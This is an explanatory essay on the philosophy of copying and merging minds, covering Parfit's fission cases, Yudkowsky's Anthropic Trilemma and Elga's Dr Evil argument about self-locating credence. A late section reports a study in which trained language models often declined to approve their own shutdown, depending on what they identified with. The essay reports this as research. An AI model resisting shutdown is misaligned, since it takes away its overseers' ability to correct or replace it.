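# Copying and merging minds: why it looks harmless and what it does to subjective probability

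## What it would mean to copy and merge a mind

Copying a mind means making a second running instance of it in exactly the same state as the first. Merging means turning two or more instances into one whose state depends on all of them. Nobody can yet do either to a person, but philosophers have long argued about people who divide. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, found the case already implicit in John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. More recent writers often imagine a mind that runs as a computer program, because people routinely copy programs and can state the steps exactly.

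Copying and merging are of interest mainly because they seem to change what a person should expect to experience next, even though neither seems to alter anything the person believes or remembers. A suitable series of copies and mergers would appear to make a lottery win almost certain from the ticket-holder's point of view.

### The working assumption

The computer versions of the puzzle assume functionalism, the view that the pattern of a mind's processing determines what that mind thinks and feels, whatever material it runs on. This pattern consists of which states cause which others. If functionalism is right, a program that reproduces the pattern of a person's brain has experiences like that person's.

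The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) defends the view in *Mind Uploading* with a story about gradual replacement. Tiny machines replace a brain's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including their reports that everything feels normal. Consciousness must then vanish suddenly, fade away or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could switch it off. If it faded, people could lose most of their inner life and sincerely notice nothing. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness stays, though he grants that the other outcomes are logically possible. He also assumes that a computer can reproduce what each part of the brain does, which would be false if some parts worked in a way that no program can compute.

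Biological theorists of consciousness reject the assumption because they hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. John Searle, the best-known critic of the computational view, argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to make a machine understand anything, however human its behaviour. Others hold that the mind depends on quantum processes in the brain, which would also rule out a simulation on an ordinary computer. On all these views the copied program is not a mind, so the puzzle does not arise for programs. It can still arise for living brains, as Parfit's example shows.

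Under this assumption, minds with the same pattern have the same kind of experience, but they aren't necessarily the same person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of conscious states, but someone who killed Chalmers and spared the twin would still have killed Chalmers. Philosophers disagree about what else a person's survival requires. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, and 31% leaned towards the view that the person dies.

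### Stopping, copying and restarting

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, describes the copying procedure as "stop, copy, paste, start". Suppose Ruth's mind runs as a program on one machine, and an operator halts the program between two steps of its computation. Her whole state, including the thought she was halfway through, is stored in the machine's memory as a long string of bits, which does not change until somebody starts the machine again. Ruth could not tell whether the halt had lasted a second or a century without looking at a clock afterwards.

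The operator then writes the same string into a second machine. At this point there are two stored states that match in every bit, and no Ruth is running anywhere. Finally the operator connects the first machine to a camera in a red room and the second to a camera in a green room, and starts both. Each instance remembers Ruth's life up to the halt, and each owes its state causally to hers. Each is therefore a successor of Ruth: a later instance that continues an earlier mind through memory and causal descent. (Parfit's phrase for much the same thing is "descendant self".)

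Copying alone does not make the two instances differ. A deterministic program that receives the same inputs passes through the same states, so if both cameras showed the same red wall, the two instances would keep thinking the same thoughts. Yudkowsky makes the point with the Ebborians, imaginary creatures whose flat brains can split down their thickness. If the Ebborians computed digitally, the two halves would stay synchronised as long as they received the same sensory input. Ruth's successors diverge when the first images arrive from the cameras, and the difference spreads to whatever each then thinks about the colour.

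An operator can also edit a mind by changing its contents directly, for instance by writing into Ruth's memory a belief that the room is red. Copying Ruth, by contrast, leaves every bit of the string as it was.

### Four ways back to one instance

Suppose the operator now wants a single Ruth again. Writers on the subject describe several procedures that end with one mind but differ in what they destroy.

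If the two instances are still identical, the operator can merge them by comparison. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the operator compares the two programs bit by bit, copying each matching bit into the result and deleting the whole program if any bits differ. Thus 1011 and 1011 yield 1011, while 1011 and 1001 yield nothing. Keeping one program and discarding the other would leave the same string, but that string would not depend on the discarded program. Under the bit-by-bit rule, the result seems to depend equally on both originals, because a change to any bit of either would have left no program. One may doubt whether this dependence matters to the person who wakes up, since it shows up only in what would have happened otherwise, but it does at least distinguish merging from switching one instance off.

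The same procedure would destroy Ruth if applied to the red and green instances as they stand. The operator must first erase every difference between them, because a single leftover bit, in a mood or a half-formed association with the colour, would spoil the comparison. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, describe a merger of this kind. A device duplicates an agent called Freya, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. Each looks around before the experimenters put both back to sleep, erase their memories of the rooms, and merge them into one Freya, who wakes in a third room remembering neither colour. Jones and Müller think she would surely take herself to be the person who arrived at the laboratory, since people do not generally think that forgetting turns someone into somebody else. They regard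 it as unclear whether she can truly say "I was in the green room", or even "I was in both", until somebody supplies an account of personal identity. Erasing memories changes the contents of a mind directly, so this kind of merger involves editing, unlike a merger of instances that are still identical.

The operator could instead delete the green instance and let the red one run on. Everything the green instance saw and thought since the copying would then be lost. People may differ over how bad that is. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) suggests that a mind with a flexible sense of identity might regard the deletion of one copy as no different from a brief amnesia. If the two instances were still identical when the green one was deleted, no memory is lost, and whether anything else is lost depends on whether identical instances count separately.

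Sotala and Valpola study a more ambitious operation, coalescence, which joins two or more previously separate minds into one. They imagine linking two brains in the way the two halves of a single brain are linked, where the main connection has 200 to 250 million fibres. In time, whatever one mind can consciously call up becomes available to the other. If Albert and Bob coalesce, the resulting "Albob" remembers doing what Albert did and what Bob did. In *When Two Become One*, Zohny and Savulescu (2024) treat such mergers as a matter of degree, ranging from couples who text and call each other a great deal to a "singular duo" with one unified psychology.

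Coalescence, the joining of two different people, changes both of them. Parfit, who calls it fusion, imagines that a man who hates red hair and always votes Labour fuses with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and is a floating voter. Anything odd about what the two should have expected would be hard to separate from this change of character, so coalescence is of little use for isolating how the number of instances affects expectation. To isolate that effect, the instances need to start and end as one person, with as little lost in between as possible.

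Jones and Müller estimate that if an ordinary classical computer can simulate a human mind at all, then dividing the mind, merging it or running about ten copies in parallel would slow the simulation by a factor of not much more than a hundred. They assume that the simulation needs about 10¹⁵ bits of storage, though estimates range from 10⁹ to 10²⁸ bits. They also assume, among other things about brain emulation, that the brain does not process information at the quantum level.

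### Credence, self-locating belief and anticipation

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. If Ruth trusts the operator, then before the copying she has a credence close to 1 that one instance will wake in the red room and another in the green room.

Suppose the two instances wake with their cameras still off. Each knows the whole arrangement, including which machine serves which room, but not whether *she* is in the red room. Her belief about that is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, and it can stay uncertain even when she knows every impersonal fact. The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a similar question on a mailing list in 1997, in a message preserved in a reply, *Re: copying related probability question* (Yudkowsky, 1997). An experimenter gives a volunteer a sleeping pill, tosses a fair coin, and on heads makes an exact duplicate. On waking,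 the original and any duplicate must each answer the question "What is the probability that you are a clone?" The coin adds ordinary uncertainty about the world, but a volunteer who learned that it had landed heads would still not know whether she was the clone.

Anticipation is the probability a person gives to having a certain experience next, as distinct from the probability that someone will have it. Before the copying, Ruth is certain that someone will see red and that someone will see green, but she can still wonder how strongly to expect red herself. There is only one Ruth at this point and she knows which room she is in, so she is not uncertain about her location. Yudkowsky tentatively answers that she should anticipate each colour with probability one half. No outside observer could check this figure. Jones and Müller point out that any value between 0 and 1 for Freya's private probability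 of seeing green fits everything that classical physics predicts for the people watching her.

### The fission puzzle

When Ruth asks what she will see, she seems to assume that one of the two successors will be her. Parfit showed how hard it is to justify that assumption, using a case from the philosopher David Wiggins. A surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half in a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the man's character and seem to remember his life. Parfit considers three answers to the question of what has happened to the original man.

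People have survived with half of their brain destroyed, and most of us would agree that a man whose whole brain went into a new body would survive. So it seems that he would also survive if one half went into a new body and the other half perished. In the case we are considering, both halves do well, and Parfit asks how this "double success" could be a failure to survive.

Nothing could make him survive as one of the two people and not the other, because the halves of his brain are exactly similar, and so at first are the people who result.

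The remaining possibility is that Ruth survives as both instances. If this means that she is identical with each of them, then the red instance and the green instance must be identical with each other. But they are not, because one is looking at a red wall and the other at a green wall, and they may go on to lead quite different lives.

One could reply that the two are a single person with a divided mind, which Parfit does not think absurd. He imagines being able to disconnect the halves of his brain at will, and doing so near the end of a maths exam to try two methods on the last problem. Each stream of thought seems continuous with what came before. When he reunites them, he seems to remember doing two calculations, each without being aware of the other. It is natural to speak of one person throughout this story because the separation is short and there is only one body. After Wiggins's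 operation, however, the two could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, and Parfit thinks it would be intolerable to deny that they were different people.

The case may look less balanced for a program, since one of Ruth's successors stays on the old machine. Chalmers observes that when someone scans a brain into a computer and leaves the brain alive, it is natural to treat the biological person as the original and the upload as a branch. Some philosophers generalize this into the theory that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The operator can remove the imbalance by copying Ruth onto two new machines and wiping the old one, so that neither successor is more closely related to her than the other. Chalmers thinks that an optimist about uploading does best to treat even the unbalanced case as fission, with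 the two successors having equal status.

Parfit drops the question of which of the two is the original. *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (Parfit, 1993) restates his argument that identity cannot be what matters in survival. Identity is a one-one relation, so one person cannot be identical with two different people. What matters in survival need not be one-one, because the man's relation to each of the two contains everything that would have mattered had only that one existed. Both successors are psychologically continuous with the original, but they need not be continuous with each other, since psychological continuity, as Parfit defines it, runs in one direction of time.

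The argument depends on the premise that division takes nothing away. Parfit supports it by comparing each half of the case with a single successful transplant, which nearly everyone would count as survival. He argues that the original person has the same relation to each successor as to the recipient of a single transplant, and that the only difference is that there are two successors. Peter Unger disagrees, and holds that division brings a "loss of focus" that a person could reasonably regret. Parfit regards the question "Would I be either of them?" as empty, because one can know everything that will happen without answering it, and he considers "neither" merely the tidiest description. Ruth could accept Parfit's view, care about both successors as she cares about herself, and still have no rule for dividing her anticipation between red and green.

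## Why copying and merging seem harmless when editing a brain does not

Suppose Ruth has bought a lottery ticket, and an operator halts her program before the draw. The operator adds a vivid memory of the winning numbers matching hers, and she wakes up sure that she has won. Nobody would find this puzzling, because the operator has tampered with her mind and her new belief is no evidence about the draw.

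Copying leaves every bit of Ruth's halted state as it was, and merging two identical instances produces a string with the same bits as each of them. Unlike an edit, copying a mind or merging identical instances of it changes only the number of instances, not what is in the mind.

Copying and merging therefore seem unable to interfere with Ruth's expectations as the edit did. A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* rejects this contrast, arguing that copying and merging are invasive surgery on the mind and look harmless only because each step seems non-invasive. If a surgeon directly changed the subjective probabilities in a brain, nobody would be surprised that the person ended up with different ones. The commenter thinks that in the copying case, our feeling that the procedure leaves the brain undamaged collides with our firm ideas about how probability behaves in an undamaged brain. So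 when the probabilities come out strange, the operator seems to have altered what it is *correct* to expect. The commenter concludes that the procedure is an arbitrary modification of the brain, after which one could expect anything.

The commenter adds, plausibly, that human intuitions about expectation suit beings that nobody copies or merges. But the comparison with surgery does not show where the damage from copying is. One could point to the bits that hold the false scene after the edit, while each instance made by copying is identical to the original string. If copying damages Ruth, the damage must lie outside the contents of her mind, perhaps in her relation to her successors.

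### Three tests of harm

The commenter does not say what would count as damage. One can reconstruct three tests from the way people argue about these cases.

One test is whether every successor's inner state is the same as it would have been if the operator had only halted and restarted Ruth. Copying and merging identical instances both pass this test, but implanting the false memory of a win fails it. The instance in the green room does come to remember green, but so would Ruth if the operator had pointed her old camera at a green wall.

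Erasing the instances' differences before merging them is harder to judge. Suppose the operator restores the red and green instances to their exact state at the halt, and then merges them. The result is just what Ruth would have been after a long pause. But compared with the red instance a moment before the erasure, it has lost everything that happened since the copying. The second comparison seems fairer, because the red instance is awake, has something to lose and could object.

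Another test is whether any successor could notice or report damage. Ruth will discover the edit when her false memory clashes with the world, even if a skilful operator has left nothing for her to find by introspection. An instance can't tell by introspection whether another instance exists. Yudkowsky relies on this in *The Anthropic Trilemma* when he says that people can't tell how many processors they run on, and so should feel nothing when a merger reduces the number. Another commenter replies that they would also feel nothing if no instance ever woke up again. The test can therefore reveal some damage, but passing it is only weak evidence that there was none, since someone who has died wouldn't notice that either.

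The remaining test is whether the operation changes what the subject should expect. If Ruth knows the operator plans to edit her, she should expect to wake up seeming to remember a win, but she should not think a win any more likely than before. Copying does seem to change what she should expect to see. Suppose her old machine faces a red wall. If the operator restarts only that machine, she can be sure of seeing red. If the operator also starts a second instance in front of a green wall, her probability of seeing red seems to drop to one half, although nobody has touched the first machine, its camera or its wall.

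| Operation | Does a successor's inner state differ? | Could a successor notice? | Does it change what the subject should expect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing in a false memory of a win | Yes | Yes, on checking the ticket | She should expect to remember a win, but not to have won |
| Copying | No | Not by introspection | Apparently yes |
| Merging identical instances | No | Not by introspection | Depends on whether identical instances count separately |
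| Erasing differences, then merging | Yes, compared with the instances just before the erasure | Not by introspection, though a clock would show a gap | Depends on how instances count while they differ |

A change in expectation is not itself a sign of harm. If somebody moved Ruth's only camera to a green room while she was halted, she should expect to see green, though she was not injured. Copying is strange because it seems to change her expectations while leaving both her mind and her surroundings alone. One way to remove the strangeness is to show that copying or merging does some less obvious damage. Its effect on expectation might then be no more mysterious than the effect of editing her brain.

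### Merging instances that have come to differ

Once one instance has seen red and the other green, the operator must erase that difference before merging them, which is a kind of editing. This is a fair objection to calling every merger harmless, but how strong it is depends on how much a very small difference matters.

Some commenters on *The Anthropic Trilemma* disagree about whether a one-bit difference is enough to make two instances of a mind two people. One says they become two people at the first difference. Suppose the bit records which copy each instance is, and the original had resolved to become a Sufi if the bit was 0 and a Mennonite if it was 1. The two instances would go on to lead very different lives, and no later moment would be a better point to start counting two people. The reply is that the bit may equally well have no lasting effect. Brains are coarse-grained, so later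 processing may erase the difference and leave the instances functionally identical again. The other side objects that the number of people would then depend on the future, because nobody could say how many there were until the bit's effects were clear.

In the same discussion, one participant says that if two instances differ only in memories that neither is consulting, nothing significant has happened yet. Another compares this to a hacker who takes $100 from a bank account, which is a crime even if he puts the money back before the owner looks, and suggests that a merger might be one too, even if nobody notices it. The same participant asks whether it would be all right to remove all of one copy's long-term memories, given that he isn't thinking about his childhood at the moment.

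The childhood example seems to refute the idea that only memories in use matter. An operator who erased Ruth's childhood memories while she was thinking about lunch would have harmed her before she tried to recall any of them. But not every erasure is serious. Forgetting the colour of a wall is a real but tiny loss, of a kind people suffer every day.

Yudkowsky uses this in a variant of his puzzle. Each instance sees a slightly different scene, forgets the detail that made it different, and converges with the others so they can merge. If the instances forget without help, nobody has edited them. But a forgotten scene can still leave traces, such as a faint preference for one colour, and any trace would count as a mismatch under the bit-by-bit rule. The variant needs either minds that forget more cleanly than ours probably do or a way of merging that tolerates small differences. The operator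 could also try to keep both sets of memories, as in the coalescence that Sotala and Valpola describe, but the merged Ruth would then remember being in two rooms at once, which would change her more than forgetting a colour would.

### Whether merging kills someone

The bit-by-bit rule is dangerous for a person because a single mismatch is fatal. If Ruth's state takes up 10¹⁵ bits, and each matching pair of bits has one chance in 10¹⁸ of accidentally becoming mismatched before the comparison, the chance of a fatal mismatch is about 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a thousand. The operator could guard against this by storing a spare copy of the string, but then a disturbance would leave Ruth as she was at the last backup, and the result would no longer depend on both originals as Yudkowsky wanted.

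This practical danger shows only that a merger can go wrong. Some people think merging kills even when it goes perfectly. One commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* argues that merging N people into one destroys N − 1 of them, because each can contribute only 1/N of themselves to the result. The commenter admits that being "(N-1)/N th killed" sounds odd, but suggests comparing it with joining half of one person's brain to half of another's and throwing away the other halves, which would have been enough to make a second person. A duplicate could likewise have gone on to live a separate life, so it is hard to deny that the duplicate was a person too.

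Another contributor to the debate quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the puzzle goes away if merging minds always kills people. If most of Ruth's successors die in the merger, she should expect most of the extra copies to die, whatever they added to her expectation of some outcome.

The reply in the same comments begins with a person running on a computer whose wires and transistors are much thicker than they need to be. Somebody could peel away half of the atoms throughout the machine without disturbing the program, and this does not seem to kill the person. Yet before the peeling, the machine contained two sets of atoms that processed the same information, and either could have run the program alone if separated. If removing one set kills nobody when the two are intertwined, it is not obvious why removing it should kill somebody when they are a metre apart and receive the same inputs.

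A layer of a thick wire could have lived its own life if somebody had peeled it off and given it a camera. An objector could answer that a separate instance is already prepared to do so, but this is only a difference in the amount of work needed. So the possibility of a separate life can't by itself show that merging two separate but identical instances kills someone. One would first have to show that identical instances are already more than one person, or at least that together they contain more experience than one instance does.

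One commenter points out that the owner of the extra copies could avoid merging them by keeping them running in lockstep for ever. If copying alone changes what Ruth should expect, then part of the puzzle remains even if every merger is a killing.

### Wishes about "my" future

Copying might also change what Ruth wants in practice, even if it leaves every bit that stores her wishes untouched. One contributor to the forum debate argues that a large part of human preference consists of wishes about one's own future experience. While Ruth has one future, her wish to be free of pain tomorrow concerns one person's pain. Once she has two successors, "my future experience" no longer refers to one thing, and she may no longer be able to use a wish about it to decide what to choose. On this view, a person's values change dramatically in stories about copying, but the change is treated as a minor detail.

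Wei Dai, who raised the question about clones in 1997, says in a comment on *The Anthropic Trilemma* that anticipation and the sense of continuous experience are products of evolution that will become maladaptive once people can copy and merge minds. Suppose you will be tortured in an hour. Should you spend that hour making as many copies of yourself as possible, all of whom will escape the torture, to reduce your anticipation of being the victim? Dai sees no obvious way to answer this using preferences that take anticipation for granted.

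Another commenter gives an example that makes the effect easy to feel. An operator copies you once. One successor wakes in a red room and the other in a green room. After ten minutes, the one in the red room will begin fifty years of torture, and the one in the green room will suffer nothing worse than a speck of dust. Before the copying, you would presumably be very frightened. On waking in the green room, you would feel relief, even though one of your successors still faces the same torture. The two instances started from the same string, with the same dislike of pain, but they want different things once they see which room they are in. If someone offered to move the torture to the green room, the red instance would eagerly accept and the green instance would beg them not to.

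The objection is right that copying causes problems for wishes of this kind. However, wishes about "me" always depend on who has them. Two runners can both want to win the same race without either having a faulty mind. A closer comparison is a will that leaves everything to "my child". If the person who wrote it has a second child, the will no longer settles who gets the house, though its wording is the same. The birth leaves the will intact but creates a situation it does not cover.

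Ruth might therefore have good reason to rethink her wishes before she agrees to be copied, much as a parent might rewrite a will. This is a real drawback of copying, and someone who agreed to it without understanding this could complain afterwards. But it is a different kind of drawback from an edit replacing her wishes with others. It also doesn't explain the drop in her anticipation of red. If anything, it suggests that a rule for anticipation may not apply when a person has two futures, in which case one half would be no more correct than any other figure.

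### Losing track of which instance one is

Before the copying, Ruth may know that she is running on the first machine. Afterwards, both instances store the belief "I am on the first machine", and in one of them it is false. Copying can thus make a belief false without changing any of the stored data. If Ruth knew the plan in advance, her successors will wake up unsure which machine they are on. In either case, at least one of them lacks knowledge that Ruth had, which looks a little like amnesia.

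A commenter on *The Anthropic Trilemma* gives a version of the puzzle that uses amnesia instead of copying. If your ticket wins, the experimenters wake you three times, each time telling you that you won and then giving you a drug that makes you forget being awake. If it loses, they wake you once and tell you so. You therefore learn of a win three times but of a loss only once. The commenter recognises this as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person does not know how many times she has woken.

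The two procedures may leave a person equally uncertain, but the drug does so by removing a memory, while copying leaves all of Ruth's memories up to the halt intact in both instances. Each instance lacks information about where it is now, which no memory from before the halt could have supplied. It is like a passenger who falls asleep on a train just outside Leeds and wakes up still believing that Leeds is the next stop. The belief has become false because the train moved, and the passenger can correct it by reading the next station sign. Ruth's successor could do the same by reading the label on the machine, but no label could restore a memory that a drug had destroyed.

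The loss also disappears if the operator copies Ruth onto two new machines and wipes the old one. She never knew which new machine she would be on, because before the copying there was no such fact to know. Her successors are still uncertain which machine they are on when they wake, but neither has lost any knowledge that Ruth had.

### Physical continuity

Most of these replies assume that the instance on the second machine continues Ruth's life. Someone who thinks personal identity requires physical continuity will deny this. On that view, the copy is a new mind with false memories, since it seems to remember a childhood it never had. Copying would then resemble the edit that gave Ruth a false memory of winning.

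The usual reply to the objection that copying breaks continuity is to compare it to everyday changes. The blog post *Mind uploading and continuity* (2025) observes that people who raise this objection often grant that sleep breaks our continuity every night and that the body constantly replaces the matter in our brains. Neither comparison quite fits, because the same brain keeps working during sleep, and its matter is replaced gradually. Copying stops the processing and restarts it in entirely different matter, which the post acknowledges seems abrupt.

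Another post, *mind uploading does speed matter* (2015), discusses Wiley and Koene's argument that the abruptness of a transfer can't be what matters. If a slow transfer preserves identity and a fast one destroys it, there must be a speed in between at which preservation suddenly turns into loss. Wiley and Koene find this implausible, and nobody has given a good reason for putting the limit at one speed rather than another. Their argument has some force against a sharp limit, but less against the view that identity fades by degrees as the transfer gets faster. Similarly, the lack of an exact number of hairs that makes a man bald doesn't show that nobody is bald.

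The post also raises a difficulty that bears more directly on copying. Wiley and Koene assume that a rapid scan destroys the original brain. If the brain survived, there would be two versions of the person, and more copies could be made. It is then hard to see how every version could be identical with the original, whatever the speed. This is Parfit's problem of division again, and one could answer as he does that the copy can have everything that matters in survival without being the same person.

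Even if the copy is a new person, its memories are not false in the way the edited memory was. Philosophers use the term "quasi-memory" for a state just like a memory, except that the person who has it need not be the one who lived through the event. The copy's quasi-memory of Ruth's tenth birthday is accurate about the party and exists because the party happened. An operator made up the edited memory of a win, when the result was actually a draw. A copy that knows how it came about can rely on its quasi-memories for nearly everything except whose body was at the party, while Ruth could not rely on the edited memory for anything.

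Physical continuity would have larger consequences for merging. If the operator writes the merged program into a third machine and wipes the first two, then on this view both instances die, and by Yudkowsky's own standard there is no puzzle left. But computers routinely move running programs from one part of their memory to another, so Ruth might also die and be replaced many times in an afternoon without anyone, including her, being able to tell. A defender of physical continuity might accept this and say that nobody should want to live as a program.

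The defender would still have to deal with brains that divide. When the flat brain of one of Yudkowsky's Ebborians splits into two thinner sheets, each sheet consists of matter from the original brain, and so does the whole if the sheets later rejoin. Both sheets are physically continuous with the original, and neither has a better claim to be it. So requiring physical continuity for survival would remove the puzzle for copied programs but not for brains that split and reunite.

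### Language models and their copies

People already copy language models, so researchers can ask a model whether an identical copy counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. They trained one version of each model to identify as its weights, the numbers that training produces, and other versions to identify as their model family, their goal, their preferences or the particular process running at the time. They then described an identical deployment in a separate environment and asked each version whether it was the model itself or a different individual.

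Before the training, the models identified with the copy in fewer than 1% of responses. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for the versions that identified with their weights, 39% for family, 80% for goal, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running process. When an identical deployment was to take over their work, the versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of responses, compared with 11% for those that identified with the running process. The questions were hypothetical and had fixed options, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. The answers largely follow the definition of "I" that each version had learned, so they are evidence about how training affects a model's behaviour but do not settle whether copying a mind is harmless.

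## What a copy should believe about which copy it is

While their cameras are still off, Ruth's two instances can find nothing in their minds that favours one room over the other, so it seems natural for each to have a credence of one half that she is in the red room.

Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), argues that this is the only rational answer. He uses centered worlds. A centered world is a complete possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, so it specifies who and when one is as well as how everything is. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the marked individuals could not tell their situations apart from the inside. Elga's indifference principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence.

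Elga's principle covers only how to divide credence among individuals within one possible world, and leaves open how likely each world is. Without this restriction, you would have to think it just as likely that you are a brain in a vat with experiences like yours as that you are the person you take yourself to be, which Elga calls absurd.

### Elga's argument

In the first of Elga's cases, Duplication, researchers make a duplicate of a man called Al, in a duplicate room, while he sleeps. The next morning the two wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan, so when he wakes he is unsure whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga argues that Al's credence in each possibility should be 50%.

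The second case, Toss and Duplication, adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it while Al sleeps and duplicate him whatever the result. Since the coin makes no difference to the duplication, Al should be exactly as confident that he is Al in this case as in the first one. But there are now four possibilities: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, tails and he is the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

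1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knew the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%, because the researchers make the duplicate in the same way after either result.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

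The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies that "tails and duplicate" is too. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since their probabilities add up to 90%, each is 45%. "Heads and Al" is a ninth as likely, at 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 5% + 45% = 50%.

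Elga regards only the third claim as controversial, and he defends it with a third case, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but let only one of the two wake. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate stays in a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes can infer that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is exactly the information in the third claim. Elga argues that this information gives him no reason to move from 10%, because Al knew before he slept that somebody would wake in this state however the coin landed.

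The person who wakes should treat his memories of being Al as quasi-memories, which are reliable about what happened to Al but not about whether he is Al. One might object that he should trust these memories and conclude that the coin landed heads. Elga replies that whoever woke would then be entitled to announce with relief that he had made it, even though the coin lands tails nine times out of ten.

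Elga extends the argument to people who are uncertain about other things too, and to uncertainty about the time. A man locked in the boot of his car knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, his credence that it is one o'clock should be one half.

### Dr Evil

Elga illustrates a consequence of his view with the story that gives his paper its title. Dr Evil is in an impregnable base on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false messages, informs him that it has made a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup is reading the same message at the same moment. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes.

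Once Dr Evil has read the message, he knows that two people are in his present state of mind, and under the indifference principle he should have a credence of one half that he is Dup. He should therefore surrender, assuming that his plans are not worth an even chance of torture. Before the message arrived, he might have thought that he could ignore threats of this kind, since he does not care what happens to his duplicates.

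Elga is not entirely comfortable with this conclusion. Dr Evil could have protected himself by keeping, say, 198 brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. With himself and Dup, there would be 200 candidates, so he should be 99% sure that he was one of the 198 and refuse to surrender. The philosophers could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr Evil with millions. It seems wrong that the fate of the Earth should depend on who can make more brains, but Elga does not take this as a reason to give up the principle.

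### Objections to the third claim

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, argue that Elga's defence of the third claim is circular. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al when he wakes in Toss and Duplication. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads when he wakes in Coma should be

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

If *a* is 0.5, the result is 10%, as Elga says, but if *a* is 0.9, it is 50%. Someone who is fairly sure he is Al should become more confident of heads when he wakes, because Al wakes only after heads. His credence stays at 10% only if he already thinks he is equally likely to be either person, which is what Elga set out to prove. Azhar and colleagues also dispute that Al's situation with respect to the coin is unchanged. He has lost his certainty about who he is, and he has learned that who he is depends on how the coin landed.

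Jones and Müller show the gap in Elga's reasoning by replacing "I am Al" with "I have won the lottery" and "I am the duplicate" with "I have not won". The coin toss is independent of the lottery, but if you learn that either the coin landed heads and you won, or it landed tails and you did not, you should become almost certain of tails. Elga's reasoning therefore depends on a further intuition that Al and the duplicate are on an equal footing.

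Elga's defender could instead appeal to a track record, but it would persuade only those who already give Al's errors and the duplicates' errors equal importance. Suppose the researchers run Coma a thousand times, with about 100 heads and 900 tails. If everyone who woke had begun with *a* at 0.9, they would all be 50% confident of heads, but the coin would have landed heads only a tenth of the time. This seems to support the third claim without assuming equal credence, but the tally includes the duplicates' mistakes as well as Al's. Someone who cared only about how often Al was right would point out that the coin had landed heads every time Al woke.

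The circularity matters less than it may seem, because Azhar and colleagues agree that equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either possibility. They deny only that Al must adopt it, since he could start with any other value of *a* without contradicting himself.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also denies the third claim, but he thinks Al should not have any exact credence in heads when he wakes in Coma. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each slot a definite probability. We are uncertain whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century because we have no good reason to give it any particular probability. He represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities, and holds that a copy is uncertain in this sense about who it is.

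To show how this could affect Al's credence about the coin, Weatherson imagines a gambler, Mack, who rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. Her credence that the die landed two is one sixth until she hears that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed two if and only if horse two won the race. She has no definite probability for that, so her credence about the die becomes vague as well. In the same way, Al's 10% credence in heads becomes a range when he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson adds that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to leave it unchanged.

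Weatherson can still treat the two people symmetrically by giving "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" the same range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6. But he allows that the range might run from 0 to 1, which would give Dr Evil little help in deciding whether to surrender. Weatherson accepts this because he doubts that ignorance about who one is should be a precise guide to action, though someone with ten minutes to answer the message may find this hard to accept.

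One could also resist Elga by denying that Al and the duplicate have the same evidence. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence depends on what they know, so two people whose experiences feel exactly alike can have different evidence. If Dr Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence rules out his being Dup, even though Dup feels just as sure. Weatherson doesn't think this objection is decisive, because Elga would reject Williamson's view. But he thinks Al might reasonably be unsure whether that view is true, which would be another reason for Al to use a range of probabilities.

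### Objections to the principle itself

Some objections apply to the indifference principle regardless of the argument for it. Weatherson imagines a thousand Dakotas, one original and 999 duplicates, in cells whose colours run gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. No Dakota can tell her cell from the next one, so under the principle each should have equal credence in being in either of the two. Repeating this step from cell to cell implies that even a Dakota who can see that her walls are green should have equal credence in being in a green cell and a red one. Elga could avoid this result by counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations, which Weatherson considers a natural repair.

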